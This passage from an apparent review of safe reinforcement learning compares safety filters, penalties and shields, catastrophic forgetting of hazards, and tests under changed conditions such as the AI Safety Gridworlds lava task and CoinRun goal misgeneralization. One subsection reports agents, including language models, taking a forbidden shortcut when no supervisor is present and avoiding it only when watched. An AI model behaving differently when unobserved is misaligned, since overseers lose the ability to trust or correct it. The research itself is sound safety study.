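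Both methods flagged an action if the predicted tilt at the next decision exceeded a limit of about 9 to 12 degrees. Under the override, a backup controller replaced any flagged action and the agent lost 100 points of reward. Under the Lagrangian method, which had a budget of 0.01, the agent carried out the flagged action and lost reward equal to the multiplier's current value.

The researchers trained three agents per method and task with DQN, a form of deep Q-learning, and ran 100 test episodes for each. They tested both the version with the highest average reward during training and the final version. The last column gives the share of time steps that the Lagrangian agents spent beyond the tilt limit.

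| Task and version | Override: actions flagged | Lagrangian: actions flagged | Lagrangian: time beyond limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, best | 0.37% | 6.21% | 7.95% |
| Pendulum, final | 0.51% | 41.95% | 43.49% |
| CartPole, best | 0.04% | 0.48% | 0.00% |
| CartPole, final | 11.61% | 19.00% | 0.26% |
| Quadrotor, best | 1.96% | 35.45% | 35.40% |
| Quadrotor, final | 12.23% | 65.65% | 59.35% |

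Haroon and colleagues report that the override agents spent no time beyond the limit, but the override was still on during the tests and guaranteed that result. The share of flagged actions is a fairer comparison because it reflects what each policy proposed. By this measure, the override agents did better in every row. The low CartPole figures in the last column are misleading because an episode ends as soon as the pole passes the same 12-degree limit. The final Lagrangian agents often failed by ending their episodes early.

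The comparison still gives the override an advantage, because the backup controller brings a leaning pole upright and the agent makes its next choice from a safe position. A Lagrangian agent that has started to lean may be flagged repeatedly. The override agents also received a large fixed penalty, so the results cannot show what they learned from blocking alone. The final Lagrangian pendulum agents also varied widely across three runs, with an average of 43.49% and a standard deviation of 48.55 percentage points.

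Results with another algorithm, SAC, are closer to a removal test because the SAC agents never triggered the override during testing on any of the three tasks, so they behaved as they would have without it. On a harder 3D quadrotor task, a Lagrangian agent trained with SAC also had no violations. The large gaps in the table may therefore be due as much to DQN as to the choice of safeguard.

### Filters used only during training

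Some researchers now train agents with a filter that they aim to remove afterwards. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combines a filter with a safety reward. The filter uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the boundary with unsafe ones. It limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h gets smaller. For example, if h is the spare distance to an obstacle and may shrink by half its value per second, a robot with 2 metres to spare may approach at up to 1 metre per second, but one with 0.2 metres at only up to 0.1 metres per second.

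During training, the filter corrects unsafe proposals and the reward encourages the policy to need fewer corrections. Yang and colleagues report that after this training, a real humanoid robot climbed stairs and walked around obstacles without a filter, under commands that made policies trained without their method fail. This is good evidence that combining the filter and the reward can work outside simulation, but the robot trials do not separate the filter's effect from the reward's.

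Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, use the filter only to calculate training targets. Their network learns to race a simulated car by copying an expert controller instead of by collecting rewards. After each imitation step, training adds up to eight safety steps:

1. The network proposes an action in each of a sample of states.
2. The filter finds the closest action that it can certify as safe.
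3. Training moves the network's output towards that action.

The filter recalculates its targets at every safety step. Cao and Borrelli then tested the network without the filter and counted episodes in which the car left the track or turned too far from the track's direction.

| Training | Episodes with a violation | Average lap |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitating the expert with its actions filtered | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
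| Imitation plus a safety penalty, at its best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Alternating imitation and safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The second row shows that safe examples do not guarantee a safe policy. *ActSafeGuard (2026)* found the same with robot arms. It set position limits at the extremes of the training data, so every example was within them. A model fine-tuned on this data stayed within the limits in 83.6% of steps when lifting a pot, but in only 20.4% when placing a shoe. The limits were so tight that even small errors counted as violations, so a violation was not necessarily dangerous.

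Cao and Borrelli also investigated why their method worked. The filter would have changed the network's action in only 6 to 7.5% of the states used for safety steps, and most of each correction's effect fell on states that needed no correction. But the network did part of the driving during training, so the safety steps also changed which states it reached and which examples the expert gave it. The researchers then trained new networks by imitation alone. Those trained on these examples had a violation in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 30.6% for those trained on examples collected during ordinary imitation. The new networks never received the filter's corrections directly, so most of the improvement came from the examples.

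### What unsafe behaviour reveals about the policy

Behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent lacks information about a hazard or a reason to avoid it, but these experiments give some clues. The drone trained without a filter or penalty probably lacked a reason to stay within its limits. It broke them because the path led outside them, and it followed that path better than most of the other policies. By contrast, the strict informed Snake agent had received the same penalty for a blocked corridor as for losing a game, which suggests that it lacked information about some situations rather than a reason to avoid them.

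The agents also differed greatly in how much harm they experienced. In the driving experiment, the unfiltered agent hit a pedestrian in about 80% of episodes early in training and 47% at the end, while the filtered agent had three collisions in total. Giving both agents the same number of training steps does not correct for this difference. When the filtered agent does worse, the reason may be that it saw fewer collisions, or that the filter kept it from seeing the consequences of the actions it proposed.

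Hamilton and colleagues describe a training method that could help separate these explanations. When the filter blocks an action, a simulator estimates what would have happened and adds that outcome to the training data, so the agent could learn about harm without causing it. If such an agent still came to depend on its filter, a lack of examples would be a less likely cause. They left this experiment for future work.

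The tasks are also too few and too simple to support a general rule. They cover one board-like game, one stretch of simulated road, and a few balancing, flying, docking and racing problems, mostly with small networks. Several reward the agent for going near the hazard, which makes the agent more likely to depend on a filter than it would be in a task like the pendulum.

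## Experiments on whether knowledge of hazards lasts

Removing a safeguard after training has stopped tests an agent at only one moment. But many agents keep learning, and one that avoids lava now may step in it a million training steps later, even if nobody has changed its safeguard.

### How avoiding a hazard removes the evidence

An agent that has learned to avoid a hazard stops producing examples of it, while training on other states keeps shifting the network's predictions. Without new examples of the hazard to correct these shifts, the predictions can drift until the agent prefers the hazardous route again. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

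Suppose the agent at the fork has a penalty of 20 for lava and has learned to take the long route, but still tries the short one at random in 1% of episodes. It steps in lava about once every 500 episodes. Many algorithms train on a replay buffer, a store of recent experience that discards its oldest entries when full. If the buffer holds 200 episodes, it contains no lava about two thirds of the time. Even then, it usually holds one or two trips on the short route, all of which returned 10. Training on this buffer would teach the agent that the short route is worth 10 instead of 6, and the agent would go back to it until it stepped in lava again.

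A larger buffer only postpones the problem. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) points out that even if the agent trains on an even sample of all its past experience, the share of that sample made up of states it no longer visits shrinks toward zero.

### A separate memory for danger

In work that first appeared in 2016, Lipton and colleagues built a game called Adventure Seeker to demonstrate forgetting. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 left or right each turn, with some random noise. The reward each turn equals the position, so being higher up gives more reward, but a player who goes past either end falls off and the episode ends. A good player climbs to a certain height and then turns back.

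A standard DQN learned this quickly, but with further training it began always moving right and fell off the hill. In CartPole, the DQN's failures settled at a constant rate instead of stopping.

The proposed remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a second network called the fear model:

1. When a catastrophe occurs, the k states before it go into a danger buffer, and the earlier states of that episode go into a safe buffer.
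2. The fear model learns to output F(s), the probability that state s leads to a catastrophe within k steps. Half of its training examples always come from the danger buffer, however rare catastrophes have become.
3. The DQN's learning target for each step becomes, without discounting, y = r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′), where λ is now a fixed weight that training phases in gradually.

The danger buffer never discards what it stores, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. The DQN therefore still receives a penalty for approaching the edge long after its last fall.

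With k = 5, every agent with a fear model stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs of the game. CartPole needed k = 20. With a smaller k, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In the successful runs, it often gave intermediate values, between 0.1 and 0.5.

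The researchers also tested the fear model on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. It raised the score in all three. It reduced catastrophes in Asteroids but left their rate about the same in Seaquest, perhaps because the agent was trading lives for points.

The fear penalty can also reduce the agent's reward. Lipton and colleagues proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in a danger state at most a fraction ε of the time, the agent loses at most λε of average reward. With λ = 40, the value they used in Adventure Seeker, and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04 per step. If the best policy spent 5% of its time in danger states, the bound would be 2, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 1.

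The experiments don't isolate the effect of memory. In the two simple tasks, the standard DQN lost only its future reward when it failed, whereas the other agent also received a penalty and a warning several steps ahead. Lipton and colleagues tried replaying catastrophes to the standard DQN more often, but this did not help. The agent apparently needed a signal about the states that led up to catastrophes, as well as examples of the catastrophes themselves.

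Separate memories are still in use. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a safety critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would avoid failure over the next several steps. They drew a fixed share of every training batch from a separate store of unsafe experience. They argue that the critic would otherwise see mostly safe examples as the robot improved and would forget earlier kinds of failure.

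### Forgetting in Pong

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, found forgetting in an agent that had both a shield and a penalty. A person watched the agent play the video game Pong and blocked any action that would take its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. Ordinary Pong does not punish this, but the researchers defined it as a catastrophe for the experiment. After 4.5 hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking. The agent, which also received a large penalty for each blocked attempt, mastered the game without a catastrophe.

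For comparison, other agents received the same penalties, but nothing blocked their actions after the initial period of human oversight. In Pong, the penalty was larger than any reward an agent could get in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These agents learned to avoid most catastrophes, but the catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero.

To find out why, the researchers counted how often the blocked agent still attempted a catastrophe. They tested it with learning on and off, and with two ways of choosing actions.

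| How the agent chooses actions | Attempts per episode, learning on | Attempts per episode, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

With learning on, the attempts continued even when the agent always took its most probable action, so they can't all be explained by an agent choosing at random and sometimes picking an action its policy rates as very unlikely. Switching learning off reduced the attempts in both rows, so Saunders and colleagues inferred that continued training was overwriting the agent's avoidance. They also tracked the probability that the ordinary agent's policy gave to a catastrophic action, which kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3 even after the agent had mastered the game.

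The second row of the table is stronger evidence than the first. The standard errors in the first row are 0.004 and 0.001, so the difference there is only a little over two standard errors, while the difference in the second row is more than four. A network with learning switched off also reflects just one moment of training, so its score depends on how strong its avoidance was then.

The agent made more attempts when it always chose its most probable action. This may be because an agent that chooses at random occasionally tries the catastrophic action while that action is still improbable, and the penalty then lowers its probability again. An agent that always chooses its most probable action isn't penalized until the catastrophic action has become the most probable one.

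Reminders became rare as the agent improved. Early on, about 1 observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, but after 200,000 frames it was about 1 in 100,000. This also slows human oversight. At 0.8 seconds per observation, a person could collect the 120 examples the classifier needed in about 4.4 hours at the early rate, but would need 110 days at the later one.

These measurements of behaviour don't show what changed inside the network. Its activations may have stopped carrying information about the forbidden zone, or the information may have remained while the output weights changed. Fitting probes when the probability was one in a billion and again when it was 0.3 could distinguish the two.

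### When the task changes

The Pong agent forgot while playing the same game. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, instead studied agents that had to learn a series of tasks. In one series, a simulated cheetah had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Every million steps it lost a leg or got one back, but the limit stayed the same.

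They compared a Lagrangian agent with one trained by constrained policy optimization (CPO), which restricts each update so that expected harm stays within the budget. A third agent, Safe EWC, combined a fixed penalty with elastic weight consolidation. This technique estimates how much each weight mattered for an earlier task and then charges the network for changing it:

extra loss = Σ (κ/2) Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

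Here θᵢ is the current weight, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the earlier task, Fᵢ is its estimated importance and κ sets the strength of the protection.

| Agent | Forgetting of reward | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| Weight consolidation only | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| CPO | 0.588 | 496 |
| Lagrangian | 0.284 | 831 |
| Safe EWC | 0.180 | 393 |

The forgetting score is the reward an agent had lost by the time a task returned, as a share of what it had gained by learning the task. It doesn't measure whether the agent forgot the speed limit. Consolidation without a penalty hardly reduced the cost, which makes sense because it can only preserve avoidance the agent has already learned. The researchers did not test the fixed penalty without consolidation, so we can't tell how much each part of Safe EWC contributed.

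In another series, which is more informative about safety, a robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug, and then repeat all three tasks. CPO's violations jumped when the button task first began and again when it returned. Coursey and colleagues concluded that the agent forgets the safety constraint when the reward changes, but the arm may instead have still been making movements suited to the previous task.

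Safe EWC avoided the jumps, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. An arm that rarely reaches the button may also have fewer chances to hit the mug.

### Caution that lasts too long

Penalties can also have effects that last too long. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained a DQN to cross a small island in a grid world. Entering the water brought a penalty and ended the episode. The agent soon settled into moving back and forth between two or three squares near its starting point until time ran out. It had learned to stay out of the water, but it predicted low returns for every square, safe or risky.

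The researchers attribute this to primacy bias, the lasting influence of an agent's earliest experience. Early penalties make the agent stop exploring, so it never collects the data that would show which squares are safe. When the researchers gave another DQN the distance from each square to the nearest water, it predicted low returns beside the water and higher ones inland, and it learned to reach the goal. Resetting the network to erase its early experience caused many more failures without much improvement in the task.

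In most environments nobody can supply the true distance to an unsafe state, so Mani and colleagues trained a network to estimate it. After each episode, they labeled every state with the number of steps the agent took from there to reach an unsafe state. If no unsafe state followed, the label was the maximum distance, usually 40 steps. The network learned to output a probability for each range of distances. Dividing 40 steps into ranges of 4 gives 10 probabilities, and a state 6 steps before a crash belongs in the second range. The policy received these probabilities alongside its ordinary observation.

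They added the estimate to four existing methods: CPO, a Lagrangian method, CRPO and Sauté RL. CRPO alternates between raising reward and reducing harm, and Sauté RL gives the policy its remaining harm budget as an input. The table shows results without and then with the estimate on two tasks: turning a pen in a simulated hand without dropping it, and driving through traffic.

| Method | Pen: return | Pen: drops in training | Driving: success | Driving: cost in training |
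|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 → 7,176 | 6,667 → 4,797 | 9% → 47% | 2,715 → 1,997 |
| Lagrangian | 4,809 → 5,963 | 6,629 → 5,311 | 8% → 12% | 2,471 → 2,001 |
| CRPO | 7,893 → 8,800 | 5,752 → 4,626 | 22% → 53% | 2,966 → 2,889 |
| Sauté RL | 3,831 → 4,094 | 9,100 → 6,316 | 8% → 15% | 10,170 → 8,682 |

Every comparison favours the estimate, though results varied a lot across the five runs. The Lagrangian agent's driving success of 12%, for example, has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

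The gain was larger when the observations were harder to interpret. On a navigation task in Safety Gym, the estimate raised CPO's return from 6.45 to 11.63 with distance sensors and from 2.54 to 8.13 with camera images. This suggests that a network trained ordinarily with a cost signal represents danger poorly, at least when it learns from images. A version that predicted only the expected chance of harm under the current policy did not help CPO, whose cost critic already contains that information.

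The estimate also carried over between tasks. The researchers trained the distance network on a button-pressing task, then froze it while a new policy learned to navigate to a goal. The policy learned faster than under ordinary CPO. A distance network trained from scratch on the navigation task gave better final results than the frozen one, probably because the two tasks had different hazards. Fine-tuning the old network matched those results and brought the cost under its limit sooner.

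The method does not solve the problem of forgetting. Its labels record what the agent did next rather than how close the danger was, so if an agent walks up to lava and always turns back, the square beside the lava is labeled safe. The training buffer also discards its oldest data, so the early accidents eventually disappear. Mani and colleagues chose this to keep the estimate relevant to the current policy, although they found that experience from somewhat older policies improved the estimate. An agent that avoided a hazard for long enough could therefore lose the estimate that helped it do so.

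### Fear learned from examples

Examples of danger can come from sources other than the agent's own accidents. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, 2025) gave an agent a memory of danger modelled on how young animals learn fear from their parents. The agent had to follow a pavement to a goal, and stepping into the street ended the episode without a penalty. The researchers recorded 38 short sequences of approaching the street and 38 of moving in other directions. A network with an external memory learned to tell the two apart, and the agent lost reward whenever its recent observations were similar enough to the dangerous sequences.

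An agent without this memory lasted 115 steps on average, out of a maximum of 150. Agents with it lasted 129 steps when the threshold for triggering the penalty was low, 135 when it was medium, and only 108 when it was high, though the high-threshold agent found the goal more often. None of these agents solved the task. Their average reward was at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for a method that starts from a known good policy.

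An earlier design of the memory compared single images instead of sequences, and agents trained with it lasted only 61 steps. Sanchez and colleagues explain that this design produced a small penalty all the time, so the agent did better by ending the episode. Negative future rewards create the same incentive.

The examples stay available no matter how well the agent avoids the street, which should protect the memory from the forgetting seen in Pong. But training ran for only 1,000 episodes, and the experiment measured whether fear helped during that time, not whether the fear lasted.

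Examples can also come from imagined behaviour. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) generates possible trajectories and has a person judge them. A model trained on these judgements recognized every unsafe state in a test set, although the agent had visited none of them in training. With the comparison methods, the person could judge only states the agent had visited. Those agents rarely entered unsafe states, so they learned little about them and often crashed later.

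### How much hazard data each safeguard keeps supplying

No known experiment compares how long knowledge of a hazard lasts under the four safeguards, so what follows is an inference from the fork example. Suppose each agent has finished learning and trains for another 10,000 episodes. The agents with a penalty, termination or a shield take the long route, except in the 1% of episodes when they try the short one at random, while the agent with a budget uses its whole budget.

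| Safeguard | Episodes with lava | Blocked attempts that cost reward |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 20 | 20 | – |
| Budget of 0.05 | 500 | – |
| Termination with a reward of −6 | 20 | – |
| Shield, no charge for attempts | 0 | 0 |
| Shield, charge of 1 for each attempt | 0 | 100 |

The budget supplies the most examples but also causes the most harm. CPO also uses a budget, yet its violations rose sharply when the robot arm changed tasks. Termination supplies as many examples as the penalty, but each one ends at the moment of harm.

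These counts don't show how many reminders a network needs to keep avoiding a hazard. The blocked agent in Pong attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes, the same rate as in the last row of the table, and its avoidance still drifted even though it received a penalty each time.

A shield can teach the agent more about hazards than the table suggests if it penalizes actions the agent has not tried, as the informed shield in Snake does. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a penalty to the policy's loss that grows with how far a proposed action violates the filter's safety condition. In principle, training can apply such a penalty at any stored state, so the agent could keep learning about a hazard for as long as the buffer contains states near it.

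In a learned shield, a safety critic trained only on a cautious policy's experience gives poor estimates for the actions a task policy proposes, as Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. For instance, a robot that never grasps a bag provides no data on which grasps would spill it. Nakamura and colleagues therefore trained the critic on experience from both policies. With this change and smoother safety scores, the robot safely completed a real bag-lifting task 80% of the time, compared with 38% for a filter that switched abruptly to the cautious policy.

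## Tests of safety under changed conditions

An agent can also become unsafe when its surroundings change but its network stays the same. Distribution shift is a difference between training conditions and those the agent meets later. Tests under such shifts can show whether an agent responds to the hazard or only to something that accompanied it in training.

### Four kinds of shift

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies shifts by the part of the decision problem that changes, such as the starting state, the effects of actions or the reward. For hazards, four kinds of change matter most:

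- Layout: the lava is in a different place.
- Appearance: the lava is grey instead of red.
- Dynamics: the ground is more slippery, so the same step is more likely to end in the lava.
- Task: the goal or the rewards are different.

Penalties, budgets and termination usually act only during training. Afterwards, safety depends on the policy, which has to locate the lava, estimate the risk of each route and choose a safer one. A shield that stays on after training also has to locate the lava and predict where each action leads, but it may use its own map, sensors and model.

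| What changes | How the policy can fail | How a shield can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | It repeats movements that suited the old map | It relies on a stored map |
| Appearance | It does not recognize the lava | It does not recognize the lava, if it relies on the same images |
| Dynamics | It misjudges the risk of a route | It predicts the wrong next state |
| Task | It no longer gains enough by avoiding the lava | Its safety test still holds, but it may have to intervene more often |

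An agent can exceed its harm budget without changing its behaviour if the dynamics change. At the fork, an agent with a budget of 0.05 takes the short route a quarter of the time. If the chance of stepping in lava doubles to 0.4, the same policy causes 0.1 units of harm per episode, twice the budget. A shield with an outdated model fails similarly. The shield for the 100-litre water tank allows the valve to open at 93 litres because at most 6 more can flow in. If the inflow rises from 2 to 3 litres per second, the tank can reach 102 litres.

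When the task changes and the agent retrains, the training safeguards respond differently. If the short route now returns 12 instead of 10, a fixed penalty of 20 no longer deters the agent, because the short route is worth 8 after the expected penalty and the long one is worth 7. A Lagrangian multiplier would rise to about 25 and bring harm back within the budget, but only after some extra harm. Termination can fail even if the short route's advantage stays the same. With a reward of −6 for ending in the lava, the agent originally took the long route. If both routes return 5 less, the short one is worth 2.8 and the long one 2, so the agent takes the short one.

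### The lava test of 2017

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a simple test of a changed layout. An agent had to cross a lava lake by a bridge. It lost 1 point per step and gained 50 for reaching the goal, and each episode lasted at most 100 steps. The map was always the same in training, but in the test the bridge was one cell higher or lower.

The researchers trained two leading algorithms of the time, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps with 20 random seeds each, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. On the changed map, the average return was −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. An agent that bumps into a wall for 100 steps gets a return of −100 without touching lava, so these averages do not measure how often the agents came to harm.

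The agents received a number for every cell of the map, so their input included the lava's new position. But that part of the input had never changed during training, and an agent could learn to cross using only its own position. Leike and colleagues chose a single training map because training on many would have made the test much easier.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" describes two ways for an agent to pass the lava test. It can sense the lava and steer around it, or it can take the route that stays furthest from the lava in the training map, which leaves room for small changes. An agent that keeps its distance could pass without representing where the lava is now, so passing would be ambiguous evidence about what the agent represents.

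### Language models on the same map

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text and gave them to four language models released in 2025. The prompt showed the map and the available moves but did not explain the goal, rewards or dangers. The table compares average scores on the lava task and an island task, in which the agent had to reach a goal without entering the water.

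| Model | Lava (maximum about 40) | Island (maximum about 45) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.93 | 43.70 |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.12 | 45.98 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.67 | 45.16 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.54 | 45.45 |

None of these models had trained on the original lava map, so the scores measure how well they handled an unfamiliar map rather than how well they adapted to a changed one. Stronger models have appeared since.

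GPT-5-mini correctly identified the lava in its written reasoning. In one episode it went around the lava and reached the goal. In another it moved up into a lava cell because it had wrongly concluded that it was in line with the gap. An agent can therefore identify a hazard and still walk into it because it misjudges its own position. A probe for lava would probably score well on such an agent.

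Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Models of every size learned the lava task, and their validation scores rose with their training scores. This is evidence that the models can handle a new layout only if the validation episodes put the bridge where it had never been in training.

On the island, most of the smaller models learned to head for the water. They apparently mistook it for the goal, since entering either one ends the episode. Ending the episode early also avoided a penalty of 1 point per step, so training reinforced the mistake. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but other runs did not. Termination again attracted the agent, which in this case may even have represented the hazard as a goal.

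### A penalty that applies only under supervision

In another gridworld, the short path to the goal crosses a marked tile. A supervisor is present in a random half of episodes, and the agent can observe whether the supervisor is there. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile only if the supervisor is present, although the designers want it to avoid the tile in every episode. A hidden score subtracts the 30 points in either case.

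Rainbow and A2C learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. GPT-5-mini, without any training on the task, received an average visible reward of 28.09 and a hidden score of 13.39, a difference of 14.70. An agent that crossed the tile in every unsupervised episode would have a difference of 15, so GPT-5-mini must have crossed it in nearly all of them. Çağatan and Zhao report that all four models preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was there.

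After reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter model had a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. The difference was again about 15, but the higher visible reward suggests that the model now avoided the tile under supervision. The penalty created an incentive to represent the supervisor, but none to treat the tile as a hazard when the supervisor was away.

### How much variety an agent needs

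In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) varied the number of training levels but kept the same safeguard, a penalty combined with termination of the episode. Each level was a 5-by-5 grid with one lava cell and one goal. The agent received 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for entering the lava, and either event ended the episode.

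Standard DQN agents trained on 1,000 levels still sometimes walked into the lava on new ones. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which agents trained with a different algorithm on 10,000 levels generalized perfectly in similar grids.

The researchers tested one version of the game in which the agent saw the whole map and another in which it uncovered the map through a 3-by-3-cell window as it moved. Seeing the whole map helped agents reach the goal but made little difference to how often they entered the lava. Visibility may still affect how often agents enter lava, because even the small window would normally show lava right next to the agent.

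### Separate networks for hazards

Kenton and colleagues also trained a separate network, called a blocker, on the DQN agent's experience to predict whether an action would lead straight into the lava. During testing, the blocker prevented actions that it classified as dangerous. Agents with a blocker entered the lava less often on new levels. When there were more than 100 training levels, they also solved fewer new levels than agents without one, possibly because the blocker stopped too many safe actions.

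The agent's experience therefore contained more usable information about lava than its policy had learned to act on. Part of the reason may be that the blocker's task was simpler. The blocker may also have benefited from having more stored data, since the researchers kept every action and its outcome for it, while the agent's replay buffer held only the latest 10,000 steps.

Separate networks can also help with a new task, as Mani and colleagues' frozen distance network did. But a network trained on the new task's own hazards did better in the end, so knowledge of hazards seems to transfer best when the task changes and the hazards stay much the same.

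Blocking the last step before harm is not always enough. In the video game CoinRun, a character that jumps badly cannot turn back in the air and lands in lava several steps later. Kenton and colleagues combined the choices of five agents there instead of trying the blocker, but this did not significantly reduce catastrophes on new levels.

The five agents' critics were more useful as a warning system. The researchers tried to predict catastrophes from a weighted sum of the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the critics' outputs,

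U = αμ + βσ.

For agents trained on only 10 levels, including the disagreement between critics (σ) improved predictions of a catastrophe on the next step. It helped less when the catastrophe was further in the future or the agents had trained on more levels. A monitor can therefore use this disagreement as a sign of danger, even if no single critic represents the danger well.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

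In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the goal instead of the hazards. In the game CoinRun, a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, and there are no penalties, so an agent that dies loses only the chance of that reward. They trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places.

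The agents usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agents kept their skills, including getting past obstacles, but pursued a goal that had only coincided with reaching the coin during training. When just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, agents went for the coin much more often.

Termination may explain why the agents still avoided obstacles. An agent that dies can reach neither the coin nor the end of the level, so avoiding obstacles is useful for both goals. The incentive is also strong far from the goal. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, an agent that dies 100 steps before a guaranteed reward of 10 loses a discounted value of about 9.

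The variety of the levels is an equally good explanation. The obstacles were in different places in every level, so the agent had to respond to them wherever they were, while the coin was always in the same place, so running right worked as well as looking for it. An agent trained with a penalty or a harm budget on the same levels might have avoided the obstacles equally well, but the researchers did not compare safeguards.

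Moving the coin was also a weak test of hazard avoidance, because the obstacles were the same kind as in training. Langosco and colleagues described the agents as competent after the shift, but they counted deaths only on levels of the training type, so they did not measure how safe the agents were after the shift.

In another of their experiments, an agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. Under termination, avoiding a hazard is likewise only a means of getting later reward, so an agent might keep avoiding hazards where doing so no longer helps.

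Changing an object's appearance can reveal which features an agent relies on. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. An agent that similarly relied on colour to recognise hazards might learn to avoid red lava, then avoid a harmless red carpet and walk into grey lava. This is only an analogy, because the objects in the maze were goals.

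The policy and the critic also learned different things from the same CoinRun levels. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases, even though the critic predicted less reward on the other side. The policy and the critic shared most of their network, so sharing layers does not guarantee that the policy acts on the critic's predictions.

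### A shield that adapts to changed dynamics

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated robots whose gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction changed from episode to episode. During training, each quantity was between 0.3 and 1.7 times its normal value. During testing, each was usually 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 times normal, and three of the four tasks had two additional hazards.

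Their shield estimates the current dynamics from the robot's own movements:

1. Before the policy trains, a network learns a small set of functions from recorded movements. A weighted sum of these functions can approximate many different dynamics.
2. During an episode, the method fits the weights to the robot's recent movements. The policy also receives these weights as an input.
3. When the robot is close to a hazard, the policy proposes several actions and the shield predicts where each one leads.
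4. The shield gives each action a score of m − 2Γ. Here m is the predicted distance to the hazard beyond the required minimum, and Γ is a margin meant to cover 98% of prediction errors. The factor of 2 allows for errors in the positions of both the robot and the hazard.
5. The shield chooses at random among the best actions with positive scores. If there are none, it takes the action with the highest score.

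Suppose an action would leave 10 centimetres to spare and Γ is 3 centimetres. The score is 4, so the shield allows the action. If the floor becomes slippery and Γ rises to 6 centimetres, the score falls to −2 and the shield searches for another action. The shield therefore requires more spare distance when its predictions get worse. It does not apply this margin during the first 100 steps of an episode because it needs some data first.

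Kwon and colleagues proved that if the margin covers the stated share of errors, the long-run rate of violations is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ),

where δ is the share of errors outside the margin and ε is the share of steps at which no action passes the safety test. With δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 6.9%. Even perfect predictions would not prevent every violation if the robot sometimes had no safe action left.

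The complete method also adds a term to the training objective that discourages actions with high predicted harm. The researchers built it on RCPO, a Lagrangian algorithm by Tessler and colleagues, and compared it with six existing methods, including RCPO and a second Lagrangian algorithm. The existing methods received the true values of the hidden quantities, while the new method had to estimate the dynamics. Under the changed conditions, the new method achieved high returns with few violations across the tasks. CPO and Sauté RL also had few violations but lower returns, and the other methods' results varied widely.

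The shield stayed on during this test, so the comparison does not show that the policy inside it was safer than a Lagrangian policy. The advantage was also less consistent under the training conditions. Kwon and colleagues tested four numbers of proposed actions on each of eight combinations of robot and task, and the new method had a lower violation rate than RCPO in 19 of the 32 cases. With 50 proposals, the largest number tested, it had a lower rate in seven of the eight combinations.

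Telling an agent how the dynamics have changed does not solve the problem either. For one of the robots, the researchers combined the results of six existing algorithms trained with fixed and with varying dynamics. Even though the algorithms received the current values as input, varying the dynamics raised the combined cost from 18.0 to 38.41 and lowered the return from 25.87 to 16.49.

### Gaps without a changed environment

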